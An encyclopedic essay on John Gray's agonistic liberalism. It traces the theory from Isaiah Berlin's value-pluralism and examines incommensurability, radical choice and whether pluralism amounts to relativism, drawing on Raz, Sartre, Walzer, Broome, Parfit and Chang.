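# John Gray's agonistic liberalism: value-pluralism, relativism and the under-determination of political values

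## What is agonistic liberalism, and where does it come from?

Agonistic liberalism is a theory in political philosophy that the English philosopher John Gray (born 1948) developed in the first half of the 1990s from the writings of Isaiah Berlin. Liberals generally hold that governments must respect certain freedoms, such as freedom of conscience and speech. Most liberal philosophers have also tried to show that these principles are right for every society, whatever its history. Gray calls any such view traditional liberalism, and he thinks the attempt fails. He holds that there are many things worth valuing, that they conflict, and that reasoning cannot always settle which should give way. Agonistic liberalism is what he thinks a liberal can still believe after accepting this. Gray sets out the theory mainly in *Agonistic Liberalism* (1995), an essay for the journal *Social Philosophy and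 Policy*, which he reprinted the same year as a chapter of *Enlightenment's Wake*.

### Berlin's pluralism

Berlin (1909–97) saw both Russian revolutions of 1917 in Petrograd, came to England from Riga as a boy, and spent most of his life at Oxford, first as a philosopher and then as a historian of ideas. In 1958 he gave an inaugural lecture there, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library describes as the classic statement of his pluralist liberalism. The lecture is best known for distinguishing negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, which is self-mastery or self-government. Its closing section, "The One and the Many", matters more for Gray's purposes.

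In that section, Berlin argues against monism, the view that all values reduce to one or fit together in one correct ranking. He describes it as an ancient faith that all the positive values people have believed in must in the end be compatible, so a final solution must exist somewhere. He blames this faith, more than any other belief, for the killing of individuals in the name of great historical ideals, because someone who is sure of a final harmony can justify almost any sacrifice that seems to bring it nearer.

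A belief can have terrible consequences and still be true, so Berlin needs a separate argument that monism is false, and he takes it from ordinary experience. We have no guarantee in advance that good things are compatible, and in experience they often aren't. Social justice and efficient organisation each leave room for only a modest amount of individual liberty. Justice can conflict with generosity, and loyalty to friends with loyalty to the public. Berlin writes that people face choices between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", and that realising some of them means sacrificing others. Better information would not remove the difficulty. Even in an ideal world of wholly good and rational men, he says, clear-cut answers would be impossible in principle.

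This is value-pluralism, the view that there are many ultimate values, that they can conflict, and that no single standard settles all their conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* finds elements of it in an essay Berlin published as an undergraduate in 1930, but the name and the full account seem to have first appeared together in the 1958 lecture. Ten years later, in a private letter, he called the unavoidability of conflicting ends his one genuine discovery.

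Berlin thought that pluralism supported liberty. If people must choose between ultimate ends, and can expect no perfect state in which they would no longer have to, they have reason to value the freedom to choose. He accepted that other values can outweigh liberty. For example, he points out that we compel children to go to school because we think ignorance is worse than the restraint. Still, he concluded that pluralism, "with the measure of 'negative' liberty that it entails", is a truer and more humane ideal than its authoritarian rivals. Gray accepts pluralism but comes to doubt that it entails this measure of negative liberty.

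### Gray's path to 1995

Gray came to this doubt after trying and abandoning several other defences of a liberal society. He began as a follower of John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher who argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and he defended the main arguments of Mill's essay in *Mill on Liberty: A Defence* (1983). A year later he published a sympathetic book on F. A. Hayek, the economist and critic of central planning. Gray then belonged to the New Right, the free-market movement that gathered around Margaret Thatcher in Britain. Daniel Klein, in *The Ways of John Gray*, lists the Institute of Economic Affairs, the Cato Institute and the Liberty Fund among the bodies he worked with, and adds that his writing showed discomfort with classical liberal ideas from early on.

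The break in theory came with *Liberalisms* (1989), a set of essays on Mill, Hayek, Karl Popper, John Rawls and others. In the preface to *Enlightenment's Wake*, Gray recalls concluding that every strategy for giving liberalism a foundation had failed, including those he had pursued himself. In *John Gray gives up on finding universal foundations for liberalism* (2021), Andrew Norton republished his 1990 review of the book and remarked that he still believed in liberal societies without thinking that liberalism follows from a single principle or suits every country. Gray soon became less comfortable with the failure of these foundations.

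*Liberalisms* had left open what should become of liberalism once its foundations were gone. In *Post-Liberalism* (1993) Gray gave a historical answer. He dropped the claim that liberal doctrine holds universally but still defended the institutions of liberal civil society, because he thought people nearly everywhere need them to live well in late modern conditions. By this time he had also turned against the New Right. As Michael Bacon recounts in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2010), Gray came to think that free-market policy destroyed the inherited conditions of social life on which markets depend, and he called it "a Maoism of the Right". He looked for a while to the conservatism of Michael Oakeshott, the English critic of rationalism in politics, but then decided that market reform had already dissolved the institutions conservatives defended, leaving them little to conserve.

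*Isaiah Berlin* (1995, reissued in 2020) presents value-pluralism as the core of Berlin's thought and builds a restated liberalism on it. In the preface to *Enlightenment's Wake*, dated September 1994 and published with the book in 1995, Gray withdraws the historical defence he had offered in *Post-Liberalism*, because it "unduly privileges variations on Western models". He now wants a pluralism that gives liberal practice no privileges. The book's essay on agonistic liberalism is therefore slightly at odds with its preface. The essay still offers a theory for liberals, while in the preface Gray is already moving towards the position he would later call modus vivendi.

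Gray changed his mind so often that people became suspicious. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books recalls colleagues who thought he was climbing aboard one political bandwagon after another. The reviewer defends him, saying that ever since he left Mill behind he has been an anti-Enlightenment liberal, insofar as he has been a liberal at all. Bacon finds the constant theme in Gray's hostility to utopian politics. This seems right, and it makes his changes of mind easier to follow. Gray opposed utopias throughout, but he came to see more and more doctrines as utopian, eventually including liberalism.

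### The word "agonistic"

The term "agonistic liberalism" is somewhat older than Gray's 1995 book on Berlin, which is usually given as its source. The sixth chapter of *Post-Liberalism* is already titled "Berlin's Agonistic Liberalism", and Gray cites that chapter in a note to the 1995 essay.

The Greek word *agon* can mean a contest between rivals or the conflict of characters in a tragedy, and Gray uses both meanings. The first fits life inside a liberal society, where ideas and values compete while their holders live in peace. He turns to the second at the end of the essay, where he considers conflicts between whole ways of life, liberal and non-liberal, and has no confidence that these will be peaceful. Following Hegel, he describes them as collisions of right with right, as when Antigone insists on burying her brother and Creon, the king, insists on the law that forbids it. Both claims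 matter, and honouring either means wronging the other. Gray names Machiavelli, "himself no liberal", as the true originator of agonistic liberalism, because Berlin had credited Machiavelli with seeing that such collisions are a normal part of human life.

"Agonistic" is also a well-known label for the theory of democracy developed by Chantal Mouffe and William Connolly, in which open conflict between citizens is a good that democratic institutions should preserve by turning enemies into respectful adversaries. Gray's theory concerns the limits of reason in choosing between values, and he thinks politics should contain conflict.

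### The Enlightenment project

Gray argues throughout against what he calls the Enlightenment project, which extends well beyond the eighteenth century. He means the attempt to give human institutions "a claim on reason that has universal authority", and he dates it from Thomas Hobbes, who tried to found political authority on its subjects' rational choice rather than on tradition. Gray associates the project with a philosophy of history in which societies pass through stages and converge on a single rational and cosmopolitan civilisation, and with an account of human nature that treats national, religious and cultural differences as superficial and bound to fade. He attributes both views to Marxists as much as to liberals.

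Gray thinks the project has failed in practice and in theory. In practice, ethnic, nationalist and religious movements, instead of fading, came to dominate politics as the Soviet system collapsed. In theory, liberal philosophers never supplied the foundations they had promised. Contrary to the project's view of human nature, Gray thinks cultures differ as languages do, and that nobody has a merely human identity without a particular culture, just as nobody speaks language in general.

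Critics have found Gray's history crude. The political theorist Brian Barry dismissed the notion of an Enlightenment project as a caricature, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubts that Montesquieu, Diderot, Voltaire or Rousseau wanted a single worldwide civilisation. According to Bacon, Gray replies that the differences between these writers are real but secondary, since a significant number shared the aim of building a universal civilisation through reason.

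Even if Gray had the history right, the return of nationalism would refute a prediction without obviously refuting a principle. He grants that a traditional liberal may treat the best regime as an ideal that societies seldom reach and never hold for long. Such a liberal can look at the 1990s and conclude only that many people are falling short. Gray's case therefore has to rest on the failure in theory, where the argument that counts is value-pluralism. He half concedes this. He declines to debate with those who still believe in the Enlightenment project, and asks them instead to consider, as a thought-experiment, whether there could be a liberalism that gave up its universal claims.

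### The theory in outline

Gray begins from the conflict of values. The New York Review of Books gives the example of the military hero and the ascetic monk, who have different virtues, all of them real, that nobody can practise together. Gray calls conflicting goods incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equal. He calls choosing between them a radical choice, meaning one that reasons do not decide. He regards all this as fact, not opinion, and so denies that he is a relativist.

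Gray next argues that liberal principles, including liberty itself, are also subject to conflicts of value. Many liberals influenced by Kant accept that people disagree about the good life but regard rights as neutral rules unaffected by that disagreement. Gray replies that deciding what a right covers, or how much it weighs, requires saying which human interests it protects, and people rank those interests differently. Liberties also conflict with one another, as privacy does with freedom of information.

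Gray therefore thinks that politics should settle the bounds of liberty. His main opponent here is Rawls, the leading American liberal of the time. If no theory can rank the liberties, hard cases have no right answer for judges to discover by applying one. Political bargaining at least yields compromises, which can differ from place to place and which people can reopen later. Gray admits that pluralism does not logically entail anything about the design of institutions, and claims only "a natural presumption" in favour of politics over law.

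The last main claim is about loyalty. Gray says that citizens of a liberal state owe their allegiance to particular institutions and the common culture behind them, not to principles that would bind any rational being. In the modern world this culture is usually a national one, and it exists because of a history that could have gone otherwise. Pluralism alone is not enough to support this claim, because a person could be loyal to liberal principles while admitting that no argument proves them to everyone. To rule out that kind of loyalty as a basis for a stable state, Gray also relies on his view of human identity and on the generalisation that political order always rests on a shared culture older than politics.

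Gray differs from the usual conservative critics of rationalism, who tend to rely on tradition when reason gives no guidance. He thinks every society has had conflicts in which tradition gives none either. He also treats the contest of values within liberal societies as a special case of agonistic pluralism, his wider view that liberal ways of life are one group among many rivals, with no privilege over the rest.

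### Berlin's theory or Gray's?

How much of this belongs to Berlin is disputed. In the essay, Gray says he aims "to expound and develop" a theory he finds suggested in Berlin's work, not to interpret Berlin or stay faithful to him. He is bolder in *Isaiah Berlin*, which opens with the claim that a single idea "of enormous subversive force" animates everything Berlin wrote.

Several reviewers objected to Gray's reading of Berlin. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Philosopher with a Difference* found it odd to reduce a pluralist to one idea, and complained that Gray had left out the essays on Russian thinkers, in which Berlin says some of his most revealing things about liberty. The reviewer also argued that whether liberalism holds for all human beings is Gray's question, not Berlin's, since one can quote Berlin on either side. Ernest Gellner, in Prospect's *Sauce for the liberal goose*, knew of no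 place where Berlin had endorsed the claims Gray made on his behalf. Michael Walzer was kinder, and thought Gray had probably come closer to Berlin than anyone else.

According to Bacon, Gray's real departure from Berlin concerns negative liberty. Berlin reasoned that because values are plural, individuals need a protected area of negative liberty in which to choose among them. Gray calls this inference a mistake, since negative liberty is itself a contested value with no special standing above the others. Berlin remained devoted to both pluralism and liberalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the link he saw between them as a natural affinity, though he sometimes came close to making it a logical one. It is therefore safest to treat agonistic liberalism as Gray's own theory, developed from Berlin's ideas. Showing that Gray misread Berlin would not refute it, and appealing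 to Berlin's authority would not save it if the idea of incommensurable values turned out to be confused.

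## What does it mean for values to be incommensurable?

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that if the side of a square is one unit long, no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of its diagonal. This shocked them, because they believed that whole numbers could express everything. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, retells the legend that the gods, or perhaps his fellow Pythagoreans, drowned the man who made the discovery public. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so two things can lack a common unit even when one is greater than the other.

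Philosophers use "incommensurable" for several claims about values. Chang reserves it for values that share no unit of measurement, so it makes no sense to call fairness twenty units more valuable than pleasure. She calls two things incomparable when nothing positive can be said about how they rank. Berlin, on her reading, used "incommensurable" for values that people cannot fully realise together. Gray's claim is stronger than saying that values share no unit or that they conflict. In the 1995 essay he follows the Oxford philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that if neither of two options is better and they are not equally good, they are rationally incomparable. Examples of conflicting values are easy to find, but they do not show that the values are incomparable.

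### Three levels of conflict

In *Isaiah Berlin*, Gray says Berlin found conflicts of value at three levels, one of which is within a single morality. Modern liberals regard liberty, equality, fairness and welfare as good in themselves, but these goods conflict in practice, and Gray thinks no overarching standard settles the conflicts. For example, a heavy inheritance tax may give children a more equal start while reducing parents' freedom to pass on what they own.

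Conflicts also arise within a single value. Equality of opportunity can conflict with equality of outcome, because people who compete on equal terms usually end up with unequal rewards, and a government can keep the rewards equal only by interfering with the competition. Gray says the same of liberty, since freedom of information can conflict with privacy. These internal conflicts are important to his argument with other liberals because even someone who valued only liberty would face them.

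The widest conflicts are between whole ways of life. Cultures have overlapping moralities but admire different virtues, and some of these virtues depend on social structures that cannot coexist. In *Pluralismo de valores, liberalismo y modus vivendi*, Elena Rodríguez-Fontenla (2021) says Gray thinks culture affects the narrower conflicts too. Friendship and justice may be incommensurable in one way of life, because of its conventions, but not in another. Two cultures may even understand friendship so differently that their versions of it are incommensurable.

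Gray thinks incommensurability occurs at all three levels, but it is harder to establish at the widest, between whole ways of life. Someone torn between liberty and equality already values both. But to judge that neither of two ways of life is better, a person has to understand both from the inside, which few people do.

### Goods that cannot be combined

Some incommensurable goods can be combined. A town can pay for both a museum and a clinic, and a parent can divide the week between work and children. If the goods are incommensurable, Gray says, there is no best combination of them. Other goods are uncombinable, which means that their nature prevents people from realising them together in one life or one society. If these are incommensurable, there is no right ranking of them, and Gray considers this the deepest form of incommensurability.

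Gray's examples are uneven. He says that greater self-knowledge can weaken an artist whose work draws on unresolved emotional conflict. Berlin had suggested something similar, more cautiously, in a 1982 letter to the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, printed in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *More Explaining*. He wondered whether Kafka, Dostoevsky or Heine would have written as they did if psychoanalysis had made them "normal", and said that he did not know but thought it might well have affected their art. Gray also says that compassion is rarely found in people with a rigorous sense of justice. Even if this is true, it is only a psychological tendency, and a few exceptions would show that the two virtues can be combined. Berlin's letter contains a more convincing example. He thought it conceptually impossible to be spontaneous and efficient at once, if efficiency means careful planning,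 because acting spontaneously partly means not planning.

Goods can be uncombinable without being incommensurable. Someone who can accept only one of two jobs may still know which is better. Michael Walzer makes the same point about whole lives in his 1995 review of Gray's book for The New York Review of Books. Even if we could rank the lives of a Greek hero, a Christian saint and a modern analytic philosopher, he argues, we could not live all three at once. He adds that one person might live them in turn, though their life would not be a story of reaching maturity.

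A sense of loss does not prove incommensurability. Raz says of choices between different kinds of good that "even in success there is a loss", and Gray emphasizes the irreparable losses that conflicts of value bring. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports the philosopher James Griffin's reply that people confuse incommensurability with irreplaceability. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla does not replace it. The same may be true of much more serious choices. Regret shows that the goods differ in kind, but one may still be better than the other.

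### Raz's test

Raz offers a test for incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Gray adopts it. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other.

Raz's example of a choice between different kinds of good is giving up family life for a career as a sailor. Suppose a man judges that a particular voyage is neither better nor worse than staying with his family. To test whether the two are exactly equal in value, imagine that the ship's owners offer slightly better pay and change nothing else. The better-paid voyage is better than the original one, so if the original were exactly equal to family life, the better-paid voyage would have to be better than family life too. Yet the man may reasonably judge that it is not, since a little more money hardly settles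 a question of this sort. If both judgments are right, the original voyage is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to family life.

Raz calls this a failure of transitivity, which can mislead, because "better than" remains transitive here. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. A violation would therefore need two "better than" comparisons, and here there is only one: the better-paid voyage is better than the original voyage, but neither voyage is better or worse than family life.

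The relation "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive. It holds between the better-paid voyage and family life, and between family life and the original voyage, but not between the two voyages. Family life cannot be better than the better-paid voyage, because it would then also be better than the original voyage, and we assumed that it isn't. Exact equality is transitive, so options that are neither better nor worse than each other are not always exactly equal.

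Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar argument about preferences to the 1950s. The argument is importantly limited, because large improvements often do settle which option is better. The voyage may well be better than staying if it would make the man rich enough to support his family for life, and staying is better if the ship is likely to sink. So particular options are incommensurable, usually within some middle range. When Gray says that liberty and equality are incommensurable, he cannot mean that every loss of one is incomparable with every gain in the other. He seems to accept this, because he says only that values are "sometimes" incommensurable.

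Options also have to be compared in some respect. The better-paid voyage is a better source of income than family life, even if the two are incomparable as ways to live. Chang argues that values have no ranking in the abstract, even where one seems obvious. An emergency doctor who works sixteen hours a day instead of twenty, and spends some of the remaining time eating well, has not made a mistake about value, even though human life may seem more valuable than the pleasure of a good meal. Chang's argument helps Gray against anyone who wants a fixed ranking of values, but it also means that he has to make his case separately for each conflict.

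Raz thinks social conventions can make some goods incommensurable. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that part of being someone's companion is believing that companionship and money cannot be compared. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more, since anyone who took the money would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that incommensurability would then depend on which conventions a person takes part in. She also thinks the indignation expresses a very emphatic comparison, because friends and spouses put companionship above money and never the reverse. The dependence on convention should trouble Gray less than most, since he thinks many values belong to particular ways of life. But incommensurability of this kind could disappear if the conventions changed.

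### Is a radical choice groundless?

Gray says that a radical choice between incommensurable options "is not, and cannot be, reason-based", and that it is a groundless decision or commitment. This goes further than Raz's test. The man in the example has no reason that shows the voyage to be better or worse than family life, but he has reasons to go and reasons to stay.

The best-known case of such a choice comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's lecture *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946), which describes a pupil in occupied France who lived alone with his mother. His father had become a collaborator, and his brother had been killed in 1940. The young man could stay with his mother, who depended on him, or leave for England to join the Free French. Sartre considers whether established moral doctrines could help the pupil. A Christian should love his neighbour, but the neighbour might be his mother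 or his countrymen. A Kantian should never treat people merely as means, but the pupil seems to do so whichever way he chooses. Sartre told him that he was free, and so had to choose.

Walzer grants that Berlin sometimes writes in this existentialist way, but thinks that Gray overstates his position. Walzer argues that people can have good reasons for a choice without having "conclusive, knockdown reasons", so a decision made without certain knowledge of the right thing to do need not be groundless. He thinks Gray makes pluralism seem harder to live with than it is, as if pluralists had to be heroes who live without the comfort of certainty. Most people, in his view, find some plausible ground for their plans and settle down, without believing that any other choice would have been wrong.

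Walzer is right about the word "groundless", because the student's decision has grounds, though they do not rule out the alternative. He can explain staying by saying that his mother needed him, or leaving by saying that France needed him, and either is a good reason. He lacks a further reason that shows one choice to be better than the other.

Walzer separately objects that one choice often makes better sense than another in a person's concrete circumstances. If the student has an aunt who would gladly look after his mother, leaving may be the better choice, in which case the two options were never incommensurable. Such examples suggest that radical choices are rarer than Gray thinks, but leave open whether those choices have grounds.

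Whether a radical choice can be justified depends on what justification requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two standards. The first requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, which is impossible when the options are incommensurable. The economist Amartya Sen's weaker standard requires only that no alternative is better, and the student meets it whichever way he decides. Raz similarly holds that if a person has reasons for each of two incommensurable options, reason supports choosing either. Chang disagrees. She thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, so she would agree with Gray that reasons could not justify choosing between options that were really incomparable. But she doubts that most hard choices are like this.

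Berlin's letter to Parekh supports Walzer's reading of him. Berlin insists that only some conflicts of value cannot be eliminated. He says that people can argue about conflicting values, and that the values can be "painfully weighed and chosen" by reference to a conception of life or to standards that a society has formed. He also rejects the label "radical pluralism". Gray does not always hold to the stark version either. Walzer notes that later in *Isaiah Berlin* Gray allows for reasonable trade-offs between conflicting goods, and Rodríguez-Fontenla finds that in later work Gray accepts that there can be good reasons for preferring one incommensurable good to another. This is hard to reconcile with treating incommensurable goods as rationally incomparable, unless Gray means that reasons can support a preference without requiring it.

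### Other explanations of the same cases

Raz's test shows, at most, that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. Several philosophers accept that the sailor's and the student's choices are hard, but deny that the options are incomparable.

The simplest alternative is that the sailor does not know how the two lives compare. One may be better for him, or they may be exactly equal. He would then be entitled to say only that he cannot tell whether the better-paid voyage is better than family life, not that it is no better, and the test would prove nothing. The philosopher Donald Regan defends complete comparability, and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) defend it with an argument from language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one argument of this kind holds that, for any comparative, one of two things is as a matter of logic at least as tall, as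 red or as good as the other.

Gray answers the charge of ignorance by quoting Raz, who says that where there is incommensurability "it is the ultimate truth", with nothing further behind it. This describes what incommensurability would be like if it existed, but does not show that the sailor's choice is an example. Gray has a better reply available. Someone who has lived both lives, and knows them as well as anyone could, may still find that neither is better. To explain this as ignorance, one has to suppose that there is an exact sum of money at which the voyage becomes better than family life, and that nobody can discover it. This is possible, but there seems to be little reason to believe it.

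John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), thinks that incommensurate options are hard to rank because the word "better" is vague. Using the example of Sartre's student, he compares a single version of staying with a range of versions of leaving. At one end of the range, the journey is easy and the student would do a great deal for France, so leaving is definitely better. At the other end, the student would probably die on the way, so staying is definitely better. In between, neither is definitely better. Broome compares these middle versions to colours on the borderline of being redder than a certain orange.

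Broome relies on a common theory of vagueness, which says that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and that a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. In the middle of the range, leaving is better than staying on some ways of making "better" precise, but not on others. A small improvement, such as a slightly safer boat, may change the result on a few of these but not all. Vagueness would therefore explain why the improvement does not settle the choice, without appealing to incomparability.

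His main argument for this view is a puzzle. Suppose the student can stay or take a fairly safe route to Britain, and he decides to stay. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he changes his mind and takes it. He ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one. If staying is truly incommensurable with both routes, each choice was permissible, so it is hard to say where he went wrong. If the difficulty is only vagueness, then however we make "better" precise, either the safe route was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous route. So the student definitely made at least one wrong choice, although there may be no fact about which one it was.

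The puzzle gives some support to Broome, but it doesn't refute Raz. One can accept that a series of permissible choices sometimes ends badly, a reply that Broome once proposed himself but now finds unsatisfying. Broome has also weakened his earlier case, which relied on a general principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample. For holidays, Elson prefers large countries to those that are not large, and is otherwise indifferent to size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, while it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome accepts the counterexample, though he thinks the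 principle may hold in ordinary cases. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and describes a formal model that contains both.

Derek Parfit thought that options can be comparable without being precisely comparable. In his example, two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but it does not follow that he is better than the Novelist. Parfit says that the First Poet and the Novelist are roughly equal, or, in his later phrase, imprecisely equally good. He denies that the imprecision is due to vague concepts or ignorance, and says it is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

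Parfit used this idea against Gray in a 1991 letter to the *Times Literary Supplement*. According to an AI-generated abstract of the letter, he objected that Gray had confused incommensurability with incomparability. Great artists from different traditions may be in the same league, though no scale measures them exactly, and all may be better than minor artists from any tradition. Parfit thought that Gray was wrong to infer that there can be no progress or decline across traditions, and that Berlin's view did not include this inference.

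Gray could reply that Raz's test requires more than the lack of a precise scale, since the options must also fail to be equal after a small improvement. But Parfit's poets and novelist pass that test too. Passing it is therefore not enough to show that two things are rationally incomparable, though Gray still assumes it is in his 1995 essay, published four years after the letter. Parfit seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

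Chang argues instead that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal in creativity. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor, and Chang thinks that a small difference of a single kind cannot make two comparable things incomparable. So Mozart must also be comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on back to Michelangelo. Since Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable and none of the usual relations holds, they must be on a par.

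Boot (2009) rejects Chang's premise about small differences and concludes that the Small Improvement Argument supports Raz after all. Many arguments that proceed by small steps are unreliable, since the same reasoning would show that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald. The difference between parity and Parfit's imprecise equality is hard to state. Chang regards parity as a distinct relation, not a rougher kind of equality, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Parfit's notion too elusive for a clear comparison.

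Chang also thinks that when a person's existing reasons do not settle a hard choice, he can commit himself to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. If Sartre's student commits himself to his mother, he has more reason to stay the next day than he had before. Gray also speaks of commitment but describes it as groundless, whereas Chang holds that a commitment no reason required can become a reason for later choices. Broome replies that people often drift into decisions without committing to anything, and that even after a commitment they may face options that are hard to rank.

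### Which explanations does Gray's politics allow?

Gray wants to conclude that no theory can determine one right set of liberties, and that different societies can reasonably settle their conflicts in different ways. These conclusions require many political conflicts to have no single best answer, which could be true even if values were not strictly incomparable.

This conclusion would still hold if the options were on a par or imprecisely equal. If two ways of balancing privacy against freedom of information are on a par, neither is the right one, and a society has adequate reason to adopt either. This may help Gray, because it makes a political compromise reasonable where his own account makes it look arbitrary. He would have to give up the claim that reason gives us no guidance in such choices, but his politics does not need that claim.

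If Broome is right, Gray can keep most of his conclusion. Where it is indeterminate which of two laws is better, no judge or philosopher can discover the answer, so a legislature might as well decide where to draw the line. But vagueness would also expose repeated decisions to a criticism that Gray does not consider. He favours settlements that people can reopen. Suppose a parliament gives up a good privacy law for greater openness, and some years later gives up the openness for a weaker version of the old privacy law. Each change might seem acceptable at the time, but the country ends up with a worse law than it started with. Broome could say that at least one of the changes was a mistake. If the laws were strictly incomparable, it would be harder to say what had gone wrong, although the result would be just as bad.

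Ignorance is the one explanation of apparent incommensurability that would seriously damage Gray's argument. If we merely don't know how the values rank, then there is a best set of liberties, or several exactly equal ones, and a theory might in principle identify it. Gray could still defend political bargaining by arguing that nobody knows the answer and that judges are as fallible as everyone else. But many traditional liberals could accept that defence, since it is only about the limits of our knowledge and leaves their universal principles intact.

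How common such conflicts are matters as much as what explains them. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* argues that the more incommensurability one accepts, the more options decision-makers in health policy can initially regard as justified. On every view discussed here, though, some options are clearly better than others, as when the student's journey is almost certain to fail. Gray says that if pluralism is true, cases that no theory can decide are the norm in political life. Raz's test can show that the options in a particular case are hard to rank, but not how common such cases are.

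## Is value-pluralism a form of relativism?

In the 1995 essay, Gray insists that his value-pluralism is not relativism, subjectivism or moral scepticism, but he predicts that people will "infallibly" confuse it with them. The confusion is natural, because if neither of two ways of life is better, and reasons cannot settle the choice between them, morality can seem to be only a matter of opinion.

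Relativists hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of a culture or person. A relativist can think that slavery is wrong by modern standards but may have been right by Roman ones, and holds that there is no further fact about which standards are correct. Subjectivists think the standards are personal, so "slavery is wrong" describes the speaker's attitude to slavery. Moral sceptics think that nobody knows which moral judgements are true. Nihilists think that nothing is good or bad. Moral disagreement between cultures does little to support any of these views, since people also disagree about questions that have a right answer.

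Gray calls his view objective pluralism. He treats value-pluralism as a form of moral realism, the view that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone believes about them. On this view, the plural values and the conflicts between them are facts rather than opinions.

| Position | Are there moral truths? | Do they vary with the judge? | Is there always a best option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilism | No | There are none to vary | No |
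| Moral scepticism | Perhaps, but nobody knows them | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |
| Subjectivism | Yes, about people's attitudes | Yes, from person to person | Only if the person's attitudes rank every option |
| Relativism | Yes, relative to a set of standards | Yes, usually from culture to culture | Only if the standards rank every option |
| Monism (in its realist form) | Yes | No | Yes, apart from exact ties |
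| Objective pluralism | Yes | No | No |

An example shows how value-pluralism differs from relativism. Suppose one friend of Raz's sailor is sure that the voyage is better, and another is sure that family life is. A relativist can say that each friend is right by his own standards. Gray would say that both are wrong, and that a third friend who thinks neither life is better is simply right.

Relativists also have trouble accepting the conflicts between cultures that Gray and Berlin describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the sociologist Steven Lukes's summary of the relativist attitude: "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals". If the monk's humility has a claim only on monks, and the hero's pride only on heroes, then their values do not conflict, even if monks and heroes dislike each other. A pluralist thinks that both virtues have some claim on all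 of us, so anyone who pursues one gives up something of real value in the other. This seems to be the best reason for treating pluralism and relativism as rivals, though it does not prove that pluralism is true.

### What does a claim of incommensurability commit us to?

Gray's quick reply to the charge of relativism is that, as a matter of logic, any claim about the incommensurability of values "is a claim to moral knowledge". Someone who calls liberty and equality incommensurable is saying that both are good, that neither is better in the case at hand, and that learning more would not change this. A moral sceptic cannot consistently assert any of these things.

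The argument also excludes nihilism, though Gray does not explain how. Two options are incommensurable in Raz's sense only if neither is better than the other and a third option, such as the better-paid voyage, could be better than one of them. A nihilist, who holds that nothing is better than anything else, can accept the first condition but must reject the second.

Relativists are harder to exclude, because a relativist can accept everything Gray says about liberty and equality and add "by our standards" to each sentence. The claim that values are incommensurable is then still a claim to moral knowledge, but to knowledge of a relative truth. Claiming to know something also does not show that one knows it. People who accused their neighbours of witchcraft claimed to know something about witches, which did not exist.

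Gray makes his realism look easier to establish than it is by conflating two kinds of truth. He calls it a truth of psychology or anthropology that certain goods cannot be combined, and then describes such truths as "correct moral beliefs about the world". It may well be a psychological fact that self-knowledge sometimes weakens an artist's work, but a nihilist can believe that. The further claim that self-knowledge and great art are both worth having is a moral judgement, and it is what a realist has to defend.

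Gray holds that conventions can make two goods incommensurable in one culture but not in another. This need not be relativism, because a value may owe its existence to a way of life while the truth about it is the same for everyone, including outsiders. A bishop in chess, for example, moves diagonally only because people made up the rules, yet someone who has never played can be wrong about how it moves. Relativists make the further claim that the truth of a judgement depends on who is judging.

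### Williams on moral conflict

For support, Gray quotes the moral philosopher Bernard Williams, who observed that in some situations there is nothing a person can decently or honourably do. Williams says the fact that we are in such a situation seems no less "independent of the will or inclination" than any other moral truth. A person cannot escape the conflict by deciding that one of the obligations does not count.

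Many people will recognise the experience Williams describes, but it shows less than Gray needs, because a feeling can be independent of my will without being about anything independent of me. Someone who has left a strict religion may feel for years that it is wrong to eat a forbidden food, and may be unable to argue himself out of the feeling. His upbringing explains this well enough. Williams's observation therefore counts against the idea that we create values simply by choosing them. But a cultural relativist, who thinks we absorb our values from the people around us, would expect moral conflict to feel exactly as Williams describes.

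The situation Williams describes also differs from incommensurability. A captain who must abandon either five sailors or fifty may feel that he can do nothing decent, yet abandoning five is plainly less bad. Conversely, the sailor choosing between a voyage and his family may be able to do either with a clear conscience.

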